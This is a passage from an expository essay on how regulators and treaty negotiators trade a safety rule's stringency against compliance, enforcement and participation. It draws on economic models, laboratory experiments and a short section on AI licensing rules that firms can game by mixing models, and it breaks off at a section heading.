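# Strict or Workable: How Negotiated Safety Rules Trade Stringency against Implementability

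## What makes a safety rule strict, and what makes it workable

A safety rule is a requirement that a government, a group of states or an industry adopts to reduce a hazard. Examples include a limit on dust in coal mines, a minimum level of capital for banks, and a test that an AI developer must run before releasing a model. Many safety rules are negotiated, either between the rule-maker and those who must obey them or among states or firms that must each accept the result. Much of the bargaining is over how much the rule should require. A rule that requires a 90% cut in a hazard can deliver less protection than one that requires 50%, because a requirement protects people only when it is met.

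Stringency is how much a rule demands, measured by how much it would reduce risk if everyone it covers complied. Scope is how much of the hazard the rule covers, and The Regulatory Review lists it separately from stringency among the features that make a regulation more or less flexible. Adoption is the formal acceptance of a rule by enactment, ratification or signature. Compliance is behaviour that meets an adopted rule, as distinct from a claim to meet it, and the gap between the two can be wide.

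### Can it be met, checked and enforced?

Implementability is whether people can carry out a rule. It depends on whether those covered can meet the rule with available means, whether an outsider can check that they have, and whether the authorities have the resources to enforce it.

The first test is hard to apply in advance, because the people who know most about what is possible also have an interest in the answer. In 1969 American mine operators said that they could not get coal dust down to the new legal limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Levels had been 6 to 8. According to Ashford and Caldart, in *Government Regulation*, they fell below 3 within six months and to about 2 a year later, although some mines and mining methods stayed dustier. Six months leaves little time for invention, so the means probably existed already. A technology-forcing rule goes further. It demands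 more than existing technology can achieve and sets a deadline meant to bring the needed technology about.

How strict and workable a limit is depends a good deal on how the rule-maker chooses it. Ashford and Caldart explain that a limit can be based on the protection health requires, what is technically feasible, what firms can afford, or a balance of social costs and benefits. A limit based on technical feasibility already takes into account whether technology can meet it, while one based on health alone may be far stricter than anything on the market can meet.

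Checking fails in less visible ways. The American rule on lead in drinking water requires suppliers to take samples and to act if too many show lead above a set level. Giles (2022), in *Next Generation Compliance*, reports that some suppliers sample where lead is unlikely, or take extra samples from places they know to be clean, so that the share above that level stays too low to require action. States also failed to report 92% of the violations that bore directly on health to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Such records cannot be used to work out how much lead people drink.

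Enforcement depends heavily on staff. Two American agencies protect workers under nearly identical legal language about toxic substances, one in mines and the other in most other workplaces. They have roughly the same number of inspectors, but the mining agency oversees fewer than 250,000 miners and the other about 100 million workers, so mining has about 400 times as many inspectors per worker. The law requires four inspections a year of every underground mine, and an inspector who finds imminent danger can close the mine immediately. In the other workplaces, most inspections are discretionary, and closing a site requires a court order. The same exposure limit would therefore be enforced very differently in the two settings.

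Giles, who ran EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, argues that a rule's structure matters more than the effort spent on enforcing it. The best evidence is a pair of programmes for coal-fired power plants. The Acid Rain Program capped the industry's total sulphur dioxide emissions and issued one tradable allowance per ton. Monitors measured each plant's emissions continuously. When a monitor failed, the company had to report an assumed figure that was probably higher than the true one, which gave it an incentive to keep the monitor working. At the end of the year, allowances had to match emissions, and a shortfall brought an automatic penalty larger than the price of the missing allowances. Reported compliance was above 99%. Under New Source Review, which exempts existing plants from modern pollution controls until they undergo major changes, more than 70% of the largest coal-fired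 power companies were in serious and continuing violation. The exceptions depended on the facts of each plant, and no company reported its own breach.

The comparison rules out the explanation that some industries are simply more law-abiding than others, but it does not separate the effect of a rule's design from the effect of how hard the rule is to meet. Giles also notes that utilities under the acid rain cap could buy allowances or switch to low-sulphur coal, which rail deregulation had made cheaper. A well-designed rule that required something more expensive might have done worse.

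### The arithmetic of protection

These considerations fit into one accounting identity:

**protection delivered = share of the hazard covered × share of those covered who comply × reduction per complier**

Air-pollution planners have official terms for quantities that closely resemble all three factors. EPA's *Emissions Inventory Guidance for Implementation of Ozone and Particulate Matter* (2017) defines rule penetration as the percentage of an activity that the control measures cover, and control efficiency as the percentage by which a device or measure cuts a pollutant. A third term, rule effectiveness, is a rating of how much of the possible reduction a programme achieves after accounting for equipment failures and noncompliance.

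Two hypothetical rules for the same industry each cover 80% of the hazard. The strict one requires a 90% cut, and 40% of firms comply. The weaker one requires a 50% cut, and 90% comply. The identity leaves out a fourth loss, delay. A strict rule may spend years in hearings and in court while the hazard continues. In this example, the strict rule takes effect after four years and the weaker one after one.

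| | Strict rule | Weaker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the hazard covered | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those covered who comply | 40% | 90% |
| Reduction per complier | 90% | 50% |
| Protection once in force | 28.8% | 36% |
| Years before it takes effect | 4 | 1 |
| Average protection over ten years | 17.3% | 32.4% |

Without the delay, the strict rule would be equally effective at 50% compliance, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 is also 36%. It can therefore lose many compliers and still be more effective, so anyone who argues that a strict rule is self-defeating has to show that compliance falls below that level or that the delay is long.

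A compliance rate of 40% is low but plausible. Giles puts serious noncompliance at 25% or more for most American environmental rules with usable data, and at 50% to 70% or higher for large facilities under many of the rules that matter most to health. When Giles asked professionals to guess the rate, they usually said 5% to 10%. In its guidance on weighing costs and benefits, EPA encourages rule-writers to assume that everyone will comply, but in its inventory guidance it tells planners that controls typically fall short of 100%.

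The identity is a simplification and can err in either direction. Compliance is seldom all or nothing. A plant that cuts emissions by 60% under the strict rule counts as a violator even though it has done more than the weaker rule requires, so the table may understate the strict rule's effect. Other violators install controls but run them badly, and some emit many times the permitted amount. The middle factor also has to be weighted by hazard. If nine plants out of ten comply but the tenth produces half the pollution, that factor should be 50%.

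The reduction per complier must also be measured against a baseline, which is what the firm or state would have done without the rule. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, make this point about treaties. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, though the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, so near-perfect compliance may mean only that a treaty requires little beyond what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the distance from that baseline the depth of cooperation.

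The most important point for negotiators is that the factors affect one another. Raising the third may lower the second. It may also lower the first, if negotiators accept a strict headline number only in exchange for exemptions. The strength of these effects is an empirical question.

### Forms that a rule can take

A performance standard, such as a limit on emissions, sets a result and lets firms choose how to achieve it. An equipment standard prescribes a device or design, such as a catalytic converter on every car. An inspector can see whether a car has a converter, but checking an emissions limit requires measurement. Performance standards allow cheaper or better methods, but if each firm may also devise its own way of measuring the result, industry saves money while the regulator has more work to do.

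A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often define the category by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a threshold determines the first factor in the identity, the share of the hazard covered. It is fairly easy to apply, but computation is only an indirect measure of danger.

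A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger. It is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards are required. Evaluators have to judge whether a model has reached it, and they can disagree. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has the burden of proof and chooses the form of the argument, so the rule can work only if someone else can find flaws in the argument.

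### Who bargains, and what happens if talks fail

An agency bargaining with an industry wants a rule that reduces the risk and survives a lawsuit. Firms want low costs and some certainty about what they will have to build, while unions or residents' groups press for more protection. Most of this bargaining happens through comments, lobbying and litigation, but the United States also has a formal procedure called negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and the affected parties seek consensus on a proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) describes the procedure. A committee, normally of no more than 25 members, must agree unanimously unless it chooses another test. Even if the committee agrees on a rule, the agency may decline to propose it and members may oppose it. Studies disagree about whether the procedure saves time or reduces lawsuits. If the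 talks collapse, the agency can still write a rule by the ordinary route, so a firm that refuses every compromise must consider what the agency would do alone.

States that negotiate a treaty have no such fallback. Each wants the others to cut pollution while it remains free not to, no one can force a state to join, and if the talks fail, each does what it would have done anyway. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Barrett distinguishes getting states to participate from getting participants to comply, two problems that negotiators tend to treat as one. A state that dislikes its obligations can stay out, or give notice and leave, without breaking the treaty. Negotiators therefore face a choice between a "narrow but deep" agreement and a "broad but shallow" one, which in the terms of the identity trades the share of the hazard covered against the reduction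 per complier. Barrett faults the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases for settling targets and timetables before asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

International standards among regulators fall somewhere in between. Bank supervisors who meet in Basel, for instance, agree on capital requirements that have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law. Each supervisor wants a stable financial system but doesn't want to handicap banks at home. If talks fail, national rules stay in place, and business may move to the countries with the laxest rules.

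Firms that write a code of conduct for themselves want the approval of customers and governments, often hoping to prevent legislation, and each is wary of costs that its rivals avoid. They can agree quickly because they need nobody's permission, but outsiders have no right to check what they do unless the code grants one. If the firms fail to agree, each keeps its own practices until a legislature intervenes.

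### When one rule crowds out another

A strict rule may deliver little, but the more serious criticism is that it also blocks a better one. Crowding out occurs when one rule or proposal prevents another that rule-makers would otherwise have adopted. A strict rule can crowd out a more workable one, or the reverse.

Pursuing a strict rule can prevent a weaker one from being adopted. A legislature may spend its session on an ambitious bill that fails, or opponents who would have accepted a modest rule may unite against a severe one. An agency may also use up its staff time on a few severe limits, which is central to the political scientist John Mendeloff's argument that overregulating some workplace chemicals leaves others unregulated. Weak measures can also block stricter ones. A mild statute may relieve the public pressure that would have produced a tougher one, or expressly forbid local governments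 to go further, and a voluntary code may persuade legislators to wait.

To show that a strict rule crowded out a weaker one, an investigator needs evidence that the weaker rule was available at the time (as a draft, an amendment or a worked-out proposal), that it had enough support to pass, and that the strict rule, rather than something else, blocked it. The same test applies to a claim that a weak rule displaced a strict one.

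Low compliance does not establish any of this. Companies widely violated New Source Review, which Congress had legislated in 1977, but that programme did not prevent Congress from enacting the acid rain cap for the same plants in 1990.

Support is usually the hardest of the three to establish. Drafts and votes leave records, but an industry may endorse a moderate bill only because someone has proposed a severe one, and lose interest once that threat has gone. In that case the strict proposal made the weaker one possible. Judging support therefore means estimating how much the weaker rule would have had if nobody had proposed the strict one, which votes don't directly record.

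Which of the two rules in the table is better depends on whether the weaker one would have passed. If it would have, adopting the strict rule instead reduces protection by 7.2 percentage points a year once both would have been in force, and a strict proposal that blocks the weaker rule and then fails loses all 36 points. If the weaker rule never had the votes, the strict rule's 28.8% is a gain over having no rule.

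## What economic models predict when enforcement or participation is incomplete

Economists have tried to predict from incentives how many firms will comply with a strict rule and how many states will join a strict treaty. Enforcement models cover firms, which are legally bound by the rule but may find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to obey. Participation models cover states, which can decline to join.

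### When every violation costs the same

Most enforcement models are based on Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime, which treats a fine as another cost of doing business. Heyes (2000) surveys these models in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*. In the basic version, a firm complies if doing so costs no more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of an inspection times the fine. If the chance is one in ten and the fine is 500, the expected penalty is 50.

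In 1979 Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser modeled how strict a standard an agency should set when it can't afford to make every firm comply. The penalty in their model is a lump sum, so a firm that narrowly misses the standard pays as much as one that does nothing. Tightening the standard therefore makes the firms that still comply do more, but it leads those with the highest compliance costs to stop complying and pay the penalty. According to *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones 1989), Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised that in most circumstances such an agency should set a less strict standard than it would if it could make every firm comply.

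In a hypothetical industry, cutting emissions by s percent costs a firm θs²/100, where θ varies evenly across firms from 0 to 1, so each further point costs more than the last. At a standard of 90, the firm with the highest costs would have to spend 81 and the middle firm about 40. A firm complies only if complying costs no more than the expected penalty of 50, which means its θ is at most 5,000/s². All firms comply up to a standard of about 71. Above that, the share complying is 5,000/s² and the rest cut nothing, so the average cut is 5,000/s. It falls from a peak of about 71 to about 56 at a standard of 90, when 38% of firms do not comply.

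The best standard also depends on what the cuts are worth. Suppose the public values each point of the average cut at 0.9. If every firm obeyed, the best standard would be 90, where the last point costs the average firm 0.9. With the fixed penalty, the best standard is about 71, which gives a net benefit of about 39, compared with 35 at 90. Raising the standard from 71 to 90 reduces the average cut by a fifth but the net benefit by only a tenth, because the firms that drop out are those for which cutting is most expensive.

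*The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* starts from the premise that some violations do society little harm. It argues that an agency could in principle correct the waste in a uniform rule by enforcing it selectively, but that in practice enforcement agencies are likely to give more weight to the benefits of compliance than to its costs. The legislature can restrain them by limiting their budgets, so on this view a small enforcement budget may be deliberate.

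An agency that wants both a strict standard and full compliance needs a bigger penalty. In the example, an expected penalty of 81 would make even the firm with the highest compliance costs meet a standard of 90. Heyes gives several reasons why agencies often can't impose a large enough penalty. Statutes cap many fines, courts and the public may see severe but rarely used penalties as capricious, and a firm can't pay more than it owns. Some large American corporations have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which further limits how much a penalty can collect.

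### When the penalty grows with the shortfall

Jones replied that Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice depends on how the penalty changes with the size of the violation. If larger violations carry larger penalties, a firm that can't afford to comply fully still has a reason to comply partially, an effect economists call marginal deterrence. The total penalty affects whether a firm violates the rule, but once it has decided to, only the added penalty for a larger violation affects how large its violation is.

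Suppose the same firms face an expected penalty of 1 for every point by which they fall short of the standard. Each firm cuts until it reaches the standard or until the next point would cost it more than 1, which happens at a cut of 50/θ. The firm with the highest costs cuts by 50 under any standard above 50, whereas under the fixed penalty it would not cut at all at a standard of 90.

| Required cut | Firms complying, fixed penalty | Average cut, fixed penalty | Firms complying, penalty per point | Average cut, penalty per point |
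|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 100% | 50.0 |
| 60 | 100% | 60.0 | 83% | 59.1 |
| 71 | 99% | 70.4 | 70% | 67.5 |
| 80 | 78% | 62.5 | 63% | 73.5 |
| 90 | 62% | 55.6 | 56% | 79.4 |
| 100 | 50% | 50.0 | 50% | 84.7 |

The compliance rate is a poor measure of the average cut here. At a standard of 90, fewer firms comply under the per-point penalty than under the fixed one, but the average cut is 24 points larger because violators still cut by 50 or more.

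If the public again values each point at 0.9, the best standard under the per-point penalty is 100, stricter than the 90 that would be best if everyone obeyed. This is because only firms already in compliance respond when the agency tightens the standard, and an extra point costs them 0.5 on average. After reviewing inspection and penalty policies in then-recent American environmental statutes, Jones similarly concluded that agencies short of resources should compensate with stricter standards.

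Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice and Jones's reply are both correct for the penalties they assume, so which one applies depends on how real penalties are set. Many are mixtures. Arguedas (2008), in *To Comply or Not To Comply?*, notes that civil penalties under the American Clean Water Act have one part that rises with the seriousness of the violation and another that depends on factors such as the violator's illegal profits. In the examples that EPA published, the second part ranged from about 3% to about 84% of the total. Whether the 1979 result counts against a particular strict limit therefore depends on how the authorities calculate the penalty for breaking it.

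### Lawyers and hidden outlets

Both versions assume that a firm can reduce its penalty only by cleaning up, but it can also hire lawyers. William Reilly, while head of EPA, said that opponents contested four out of every five of his decisions in court. In a 1989 paper subtitled "raise your standards and you'll hear from my lawyer", Kambhu modelled a firm that can spend money to reduce the share of the fine it ends up paying. A stricter standard increases the fine for any given level of emissions, so spending on lawyers becomes more worthwhile. But once the lawyers have reduced the fine, each further unit of clean-up saves the firm less. In Kambhu's model this second effect always outweighs the first, so violators pollute more when the standard rises.

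Suppose each unit that the firm with the highest costs in the example spends on lawyers removes about 3% of the remaining fine. If the standard is 71, lawyers aren't worth hiring, and the firm cuts emissions by 50. If the standard is 90, it spends about 22 units on lawyers, which roughly halves the fine, and cuts emissions by only 26.

Heyes notes that the result is this clear-cut because of Kambhu's assumptions, especially that the fine rises linearly. Under other assumptions, a stricter standard might still improve matters, but by less than a model in which firms can't contest enforcement would predict. In a related model of illegal dumping, Nowell and Shogren found that higher fines or more monitoring could increase dumping if firms can contest enforcement, whereas making legal disposal cheaper was certain to reduce it. That is an argument for spending money to make compliance easier before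 making a rule stricter.

Firms can also make violations harder to find. One example from Heyes's 1993 model is a plant that surrounds one illegal outlet with many properly set ones, so that an inspector who samples a few will probably miss it. More frequent inspections or higher fines make such concealment more worthwhile and can raise emissions. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect because they make concealment less effective.

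### Regulators who choose enforcement as well

In the models so far, the agency picks a standard and takes the penalty and the chance of inspection as given, but many agencies control all three to some degree. Arguedas models a regulator that minimises the sum of clean-up costs, pollution damage and the costs of inspecting firms and collecting fines. In the first case, the law fixes the fine, which rises more than in proportion to the violation. If collecting fines costs nothing, the best standard is zero pollution, even though the firm violates it. A stricter standard makes the violation larger and the fine heavier, so the regulator can hold pollution at the same level with fewer inspections.

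That conclusion fails once fines are costly to collect and the regulator can design them. Arguedas shows that any policy under which the firm violates the standard can be replaced by one under which it complies and pollutes the same amount, at lower cost to society. The best policy combines a fine proportional to the violation, just enough inspection to secure compliance, and a standard laxer than would be ideal if inspection were free. The laxer standard supports Viscusi and Zeckhauser's preference for restraint, but it results from the cost of inspection rather than from a lump-sum penalty.

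Bargaining can also change the predicted outcome. In an earlier model by Arguedas (2005), the regulator and the firm negotiate over the fine, and the regulator accepts a lower one in exchange for the firm's adopting a clean technology. The best policy then leaves the firm in violation. Judged by the compliance record alone, this would look like a failure, even though both sides agreed to it and the firm installed better equipment. Kambhu likewise used his model to justify the informal, laxer standards that regulators reportedly apply behind the official ones.

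Neilson and Kim, in *A Standard-Setting Agency and Environmental Enforcement*, assume an agency with its own aims: first to spend its whole budget, and then to satisfy both industry and environmental lobbies. If its budget is small enough, the agency sets the strictest standard it can and then tries to minimize violations. With a large budget, it gets the outcome it wants, which involves less pollution than is best for society because the agency ignores consumers. The prediction for small budgets is the reverse of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice, since the agencies least able to enforce a strict rule are the ones that write it. This prediction depends heavily on the agency's assumed aims, and an agency that cared about actual health or damage would behave differently.

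How an agency spends a limited budget also depends on the courts. *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice* (Garvie and Keeler, 1994) models an agency that takes the standard as given and divides its budget between monitoring firms and building legal cases. If monitoring is cheap and courts are reluctant to punish, the agency visits firms often and tolerates some violations while it negotiates improvements. It visits rarely and prosecutes hard when monitoring is expensive and courts are severe. A larger budget makes the first approach more effective but doesn't lead the agency to switch to the second. If the rule covers more firms and the budget stays the same, the agency monitors a smaller proportion of them and violations increase, so widening a rule's scope can weaken compliance even if its stringency doesn't change.

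### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Barrett's treaty models assume that states are free to stay out of an agreement or leave it. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. He worked out a simple case in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (1995), a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization.

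A scaled-down version has ten identical parties. Each gains 1 from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and cutting q units costs a party q²/2. Acting alone, each party cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains, so the total is 10. If all ten did what was best for the group, each would cut 10 units, because every unit cut brings the group a gain of 10, and the total would be 100.

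Suppose the treaty's signatories do what is best for them as a group. If there are two signatories, each cuts by 2. If there are three, each cuts by 3, and so on, while each outsider still cuts by 1.

- With two members, the total is 12. A member's net gain is 10 and an outsider's is 11.5.
- With three members, the total is 16. A member's net gain is 11.5 and an outsider's is 15.5.
- With four members, the total is 22. A member's net gain is 14 and an outsider's is 21.5.

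A third party is just willing to join, because it gets 11.5 whether it joins or stays out. A fourth isn't, since it would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out. The treaty stops at three members and a total cut of 16, even though everyone would be far better off if all ten joined. If all ten did sign, each would have a net gain of 50, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving. The only deterrent to leaving is that the remaining members would then cut a little less, and that is too weak to keep one party among many from leaving.

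The number three depends on these particular cost and benefit functions. With other functions, the FAO report finds stable treaties that include anywhere from no countries to all of them. But where many countries share the problem, large treaties form only when cooperation would bring little benefit. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached the same conclusion for large groups with a second model, in which countries interact repeatedly and can renegotiate any punishment.

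### How modest should a treaty be?

Some real treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases, have far more members than these models predict. Finus and Maus (2008) suggest in *Modesty May Pay!* that this is partly because members don't attempt the cuts that would be best for the group as a whole. In their model, each member takes into account only a fraction of the harm its pollution does to the members, including itself. If that fraction is 50%, for example, a treaty with six members requires each to cut by 3 instead of 6. More parties join a less demanding treaty because it costs them less.

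The effect in the ten-party example is large. Each row below shows the biggest treaty that no member would want to leave.

| Ambition | Parties that join | Cut per member | Total cut | Combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | – | 10 | 95 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 | 143 |
| 65% | 5 | 3.25 | 21.25 | 184 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 22 | 191 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 289 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20 | 180 |
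| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 95 |

At 35% every party joins, and the total cut is more than twice what the fully ambitious treaty achieves. Each member cuts slightly more than the three signatories of that treaty did, because it takes partial account of nine others rather than full account of two. Since every party has already joined at 35%, lowering the ambition further only reduces the cuts. At 20% the treaty still achieves more than the fully ambitious one, but at 10% it requires only what everyone would have done anyway. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004), an earlier version of the argument, derives the general rule for models like this one, which is to lower the ambition only until participation reaches its maximum. Even then the result falls well short of the full optimum, reaching 35 out of 100 in this example.

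At the best level, 35%, a member's net gain is 28.875, barely more than the 28.85 it would get by leaving. If negotiators raised the level to 36%, one party would leave and the total cut would fall from 35 to about 30. Real negotiators don't know each country's costs that precisely, so they would be wise to aim somewhat lower.

Finus adds that the outcome depends on where the parties start. If a small, ambitious treaty already exists, outsiders will join a looser one only if total emissions fall, so the switch leaves everybody better off. If no treaty exists, countries could in principle settle on a modest agreement that achieves less than the ambitious one would have. This is the closest these models come to a weak rule crowding out a strict one, but Finus thinks it unlikely and rules it out for the functions used here.

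Finus and Maus make the large assumption that members do what the treaty requires. In the example at 35%, a member that stayed in the treaty but secretly cut by only 1 would raise its net gain from about 29 to 32. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2020) makes this objection and proposes an international permit market with refunds, which would give each member an interest in carrying out its share. Without such a mechanism, the model explains why countries would sign a modest treaty but not why they would comply with it.

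Negotiators can also keep a treaty's ambition and change countries' incentives instead. Finus reviews proposals to pay reluctant countries, to link a treaty to a trade agreement, or to let it take effect only once enough countries have ratified. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Kyoto Protocol's limits were too generous but that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might enforce both, but countries may not believe the threat or accept it as legitimate. Barrett prefers splitting the problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

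### What high compliance can conceal

The treaty at 10% ambition has universal membership, perfect compliance and no effect on pollution. It is an extreme case of a problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised about treaties in general. They were responding to scholars they called the managerial school, who had observed that states generally comply with their treaties even though treaties are rarely enforced. These scholars concluded that violations come mostly from ambiguous wording, lack of administrative capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and that help and discussion work better than punishment.

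Downs and colleagues agree that states mostly comply with treaties even when enforcement is weak, but they reject the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. They argue that most treaties require little of states, so states gain little by cheating and need little deterrence. We therefore can't tell from the record whether states would comply with a demanding treaty that nobody enforced.

In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Deeper tariff cuts bring both countries larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. If one country cheats, the other can punish it by suspending the agreement for a time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to support a 5% reduction. Deeper reductions require the threat of longer suspensions, and even the threat of permanent suspension can't support a reduction of more than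 about 37%.

The exact figures come from one set of assumptions, including an interest rate of 5% per period. Tariffs are also easier to enforce than most environmental limits, because a country can retaliate by withdrawing its concessions from the offender alone, whereas retaliating by polluting again harms everyone. The general relation between depth and enforcement doesn't depend on those assumptions or on the choice of tariffs. If it is right, a negotiator who makes a treaty stricter without strengthening its enforcement should expect more violations, even if countries have complied well with shallow treaties. Data are needed to determine whether deeper treaties attract fewer ratifications.

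### AI rules that providers can game

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any set of incentives could make a given rule work if the companies it covers respond strategically. In the model, the regulator can't look inside a company's AI systems and sees only how they perform on test questions. It charges a fee to enter the market and offers a choice of licences, each of which ties the company's earnings to its test results. The regulator succeeds if every company with a non-compliant system expects to lose money and stays out, and every company with a compliant one expects to profit and enters.

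Singh and colleagues prove that such a set of licences exists if and only if the collection of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. (Closure is a technical condition about results right on the boundary.)

A company can meet a safety rule by mixing two models that each fail it. Suppose a rule requires a system to score above 75% on each of two safety tests, and each question comes at random from one test or the other. Model A scores 100% and 60%, and model B scores 60% and 100%, so both fail. A company that sends each question to A or B by coin toss scores 80% on both tests and passes without improving either model.

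The regulator might accept that, since the combined service meets the rule as written, but the incentives are a problem. The mixture's expected earnings from any licence are the average of what A and B would earn from it. Any licence that is profitable for a service scoring 80% on both tests must therefore also be profitable for A alone or B alone, and a company with a failing model will buy it. Making every licence unprofitable for both A and B would also make it unprofitable for the 80% service, so a company that obeys the rule would stay out.

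One solution is for the regulator to make the rule stricter by treating every mixture of failing systems as a failure, which keeps all the failing systems out of the market but also some compliant ones. In the checklist example, a model with 100% on one test and 75% on the other narrowly fails, so the regulator would have to require an average above 87.5%, which would exclude the service with 80% on both tests. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a rule it can implement exactly, such as a minimum weighted average. But a model can then make up for a bad score on one test with a good score on the other, which the checklist was meant to prevent. Rules about accuracy have the same problem, because a regulator can exactly implement a minimum for a system's average accuracy but usually not a minimum for its accuracy on the group it serves worst.

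In one of the paper's simulations, a regulator that prohibited three specific patterns of results licensed a company that mixed them equally, while a regulator that also prohibited mixtures of them kept the company out. In another, a fairness rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups, but only companies with a gap of about 0.45 or less entered, so the mechanism kept out some companies that obeyed the rule.

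The theorem concerns a rule that must make no mistakes and a licence whose value depends on one draw of evidence. A regulator with thousands of test results could distinguish a steady 80% from a mixture of 100% and 60% quite reliably, and could tie the licence to the whole record. It would still misjudge systems very close to the line, but the rule could be useful anyway. The theorem also assumes that companies know how their systems will perform and stay out if they expect to lose money. In practice, it is useful for checking the wording of a rule, because requirements that are each sensible can be harder to implement together than any one of them alone.

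### Innovation, later tightening and politics

All the enforcement examples above hold the cost of compliance fixed. If a standard of 90 led engineers to find methods that were 38% cheaper, even the firm with the highest costs would comply under the fixed penalty of 50, and the average cut would be 90 instead of 56. If costs fell by just over a fifth, the strict standard would achieve as much as the laxer one did at the old costs. The case for a laxer standard is therefore weakest where a strict one is likely to bring new technology, as advocates of technology-forcing rules for car exhaust hoped. In the treaty example, halving everyone's costs would double every party's cut but wouldn't change the number willing to join.

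The models also treat the rule as final, although many rules change. Finus notes that several environmental treaties began as declarations of intent with no obligation to cut anything. The Vienna Convention preceded the Montreal Protocol, and the United Nations climate convention preceded Kyoto. Judging the first agreement by its immediate cuts ignores any contribution it made to the second. Such a model also cannot explain the tightening, because in the ten-party example any increase above 35% makes a member leave. Something else must have changed in between, such as the available technology, what governments knew about the damage, or the penalties for staying out. These models also leave out the possibility that a weak first rule removes the pressure for a second.

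Most of these models also leave out politics. Spycher and Winkler include it by separating a country's voters from the officials who act for them. If voters decide whether to join a modest treaty and then choose an official to set emissions, those in member countries have a reason to pick someone greener than themselves, because the other members will take that official's stronger concern into account. In their model, this entirely cancels the effect of the modest terms, and the treaty ends up with few members and deep cuts, just as it would have without them. If the official also decides whether to join, the same motive can produce a treaty with both broad membership and deep cuts. The prediction changes from failure to complete success depending on who decides whether to join, which is a reason not to rely on either version.

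The enforcement models assume a single regulator who can put any standard into force. A laxer rule is therefore always available, and no opponent can unite a legislature against a strict rule or use it to delay both. The models can show that a strict rule would achieve less than a weaker one, but they can't show how proposing a strict rule might prevent a weaker one from being adopted.

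## Experiments on ambition, enforcement and support for rules

The predictions of economic models depend on assumed costs, penalties and motives. Experimenters can instead change one feature of a rule, keep the rest the same and see how people respond. Researchers have used laboratory games to test the models' predictions about treaties, field trials in India to test ways of enforcing a demanding limit, and survey experiments to test whether one proposal changes support for another.

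### Does a lower requirement attract more members?

Finus and Maus's model predicts that a treaty will gain members if it requires less of them. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) tested this with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played ten paid rounds of a public good game in fixed groups of ten. In this game, each player pays for their own contributions, but the whole group shares the benefit. A player who cared only about money would contribute 5 tokens a round, but the group would earn most if everyone contributed 50. The incentives are the same as in the ten-party treaty example, but in different units.

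In three versions of the game, players first decided whether to join a coalition. Under the full requirement, members had to contribute the amount that was best for them jointly, which was 15 tokens each in a coalition of three. Under the half requirement, they had to contribute half as much. In the third version, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. Two other versions had no coalition to join. In one, players contributed freely, and in the other, all players had to take part in setting a minimum.

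| Version of the game | Average number of members | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| Free contributions | – | 12.3 |
| Coalition with the full requirement | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Coalition with the half requirement | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Coalition whose members set a minimum | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten players set a minimum | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 |

The model predicts six members under the half requirement, but only about three joined, so the lower requirement reduced contributions. Coalitions that set their own minimum were larger even though their members contributed more, at 83% of what would have been best for them jointly. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that joining felt safer because members committed to an amount only after seeing how many others had joined.

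Players were still less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum, and larger coalitions settled for a smaller share of their joint best. The trade-off between depth and membership therefore appeared when players set the terms themselves, but an outsider could not exploit it by announcing easier terms. The experiment tried only one lower level, 50%, whereas the treaty example needed 35% to bring everyone in. It also had just ten groups per version, and the advantage of the self-set minimum over free contributions was only weakly significant in comparisons of whole groups.

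The published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), stresses that voluntary coalitions achieve less than a scheme everyone has to join. Changing the voting rule inside the coalition doesn't solve the problem. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity with two kinds of majority vote and found that the rule affected how deep and broad coalitions were but didn't significantly change total welfare.

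### Bargaining when the stakes differ

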